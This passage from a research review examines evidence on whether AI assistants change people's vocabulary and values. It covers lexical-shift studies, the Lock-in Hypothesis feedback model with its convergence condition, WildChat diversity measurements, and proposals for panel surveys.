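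*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news writing from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Words associated with AI became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8. Their use rose by an average of 15%, while use of matched comparison words fell by 4.5%. Journalists may have used AI to write some of these articles, so the figures don't show that they adopted the words themselves.

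Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against a general loss of variety. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, they analysed all 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction since 1982. On one standard measure, vocabulary became 19% more varied from 2021–2023 to 2024–2026. Words were already getting longer before researchers could have used ChatGPT to write their papers, so Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI sped up an existing trend.

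However, this measures variety within each paper, and every paper could draw on the same larger vocabulary. The share of four-word phrases that appear in more than one paper is a more direct test of similarity between papers. From 2021 to 2025, that share was slightly above its earlier range, and it returned to that range in 2026. The rise is weak evidence of homogenisation by AI, partly because it began before ChatGPT.

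Older software may have changed scientists' English more than ChatGPT did. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained classifiers to guess scientists' native languages from their English papers. Accuracy fell over the years, with the largest drop around 2016, when neural machine translation spread. The further drop after ChatGPT was small enough to be due to chance. Researchers who compare only the years just before and after ChatGPT could easily miss the earlier change.

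### From words to values

If people adopt an assistant's values in the same way they adopt its words, then adopting its words would be evidence of adopting its values. There is some reason to think they might. People in the picture game picked up the chatbot's words even though they had nothing to gain and hardly noticed they were doing it. Yakura and colleagues ask whether more important associations could spread the same way. In Rigoli and Lennon's account, children also pick up wants by imitating others.

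But a speaker gives up nothing by saying "mug" instead of "cup". She has more reason to resist ranking her career above her family, because she would lose a lot and has probably thought about it before. People can also use a word for any purpose, so a speaker who says "meticulous" may be praising an accountant or a burglar.

The most direct evidence comes from the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which people who borrowed more of a model's language didn't shift more in their values. The experiment can't rule out a link that takes months to develop, but it suggests that researchers shouldn't use the spread of a word to measure the spread of a value.

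Changes in vocabulary are more useful as evidence of exposure. They show that AI-written language reaches people widely enough to affect how they speak away from chatbots. A value that spread the same way could have reached the same people.

### Models that learn from people who have learned from models

If people pick up a model's habits and companies train the next model on what people say and write, the habits can reinforce themselves. Han and colleagues compare this to biological coevolution, in which each side adapts to the other. This process resembles the feedback loop between a recommender system and its user, except that one language model learns from millions of people and answers all of them.

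Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could entrench existing beliefs and values until the alternatives almost disappear. In their mathematical model, people try to estimate some quantity from their own imprecise observations. An AI system learns from their opinions and tells everyone its conclusion. Each person takes the conclusion for independent evidence, although his own opinion helped produce it, so he counts his evidence twice and becomes too confident. The AI system then learns from his overconfident opinion. The group never settles on the truth if

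$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

where $N-1$ is the number of people, $\lambda_1$ is the weight the AI system gives each person's opinion, and $\lambda_2$ is the weight each person gives the AI system's opinion compared with his own.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left-hand side is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Old evidence then counts four times as much after each round trip, and early errors soon outweigh anything new. With both weights at 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.25, so the repeated evidence fades and the group approaches the truth.

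Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, because in a large group even small weights satisfy it. But this assumes that the weight on each opinion stays the same as the group grows. If the AI system instead averaged 100 opinions, each would have a weight of 1/100 and the left-hand side would equal $\lambda_2$. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI system more than themselves. The model also concerns a question with a correct answer, so it describes how false beliefs could become permanent. Applying it to values, as Qiu and colleagues do, also requires assuming that people treat an assistant's values as evidence about what to value.

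They next simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, which repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, the copies' opinions converged near one extreme. But language models may be easier to sway than people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and others in which groups revised stories. Groups of only AI models lost diversity, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

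Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through a website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. They measured diversity by how far apart two concepts picked at random usually were in the tree. Their main tests used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

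Over the year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on those dates would point to the switch as the cause. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards all three times. They also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were clearly more than chance, and neither was on the main measure.

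Even a clear fall in diversity would not show what caused it. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its training on more recent human data, and people may bring it different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and describe their evidence as preliminary. The measure also tracks the topics people discuss rather than their opinions. A law student who spends a month asking about abortion cases lowers the diversity of her messages without changing her opinions.

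The word "delve" is a small example of such a loop weakening. People and companies noticed the word, and its use fell below what it would otherwise have been. But a shared value would be harder to notice than an overused word, and people who had come to hold it would have less reason to object.

### Following the same people over time

The obvious way to find out whether AI use changes people's values is to ask the same people about them every year. As of late 2026, no published panel survey seems to have done this.

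The closest study to a test of whether using AI changes people's values is *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and heard from 439 of them again about a year later. But it measured their well-being, which can fall while their values stay the same. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked to chatbots over several sessions and came to find them more useful, feel closer to them and tell them more. This study measured how people saw and treated the chatbot, not what they valued in life. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of how people fit AI into their lives, describes the cumulative effects of long-term use as still unclear.

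Researchers could give a panel the questionnaire that Rahman and colleagues used and, with people's permission, link the answers to their chat logs. People who gave up AI during the survey would be especially useful for showing whether a change lasts. In the Character.AI survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots by the second round. With only two rounds, researchers couldn't tell whether quitting changed those people's values or a change in values led them to quit. They would need at least three rounds and a comparison group of people who rarely use AI. Such people are getting harder to find. *Tailored to you* cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI every day.
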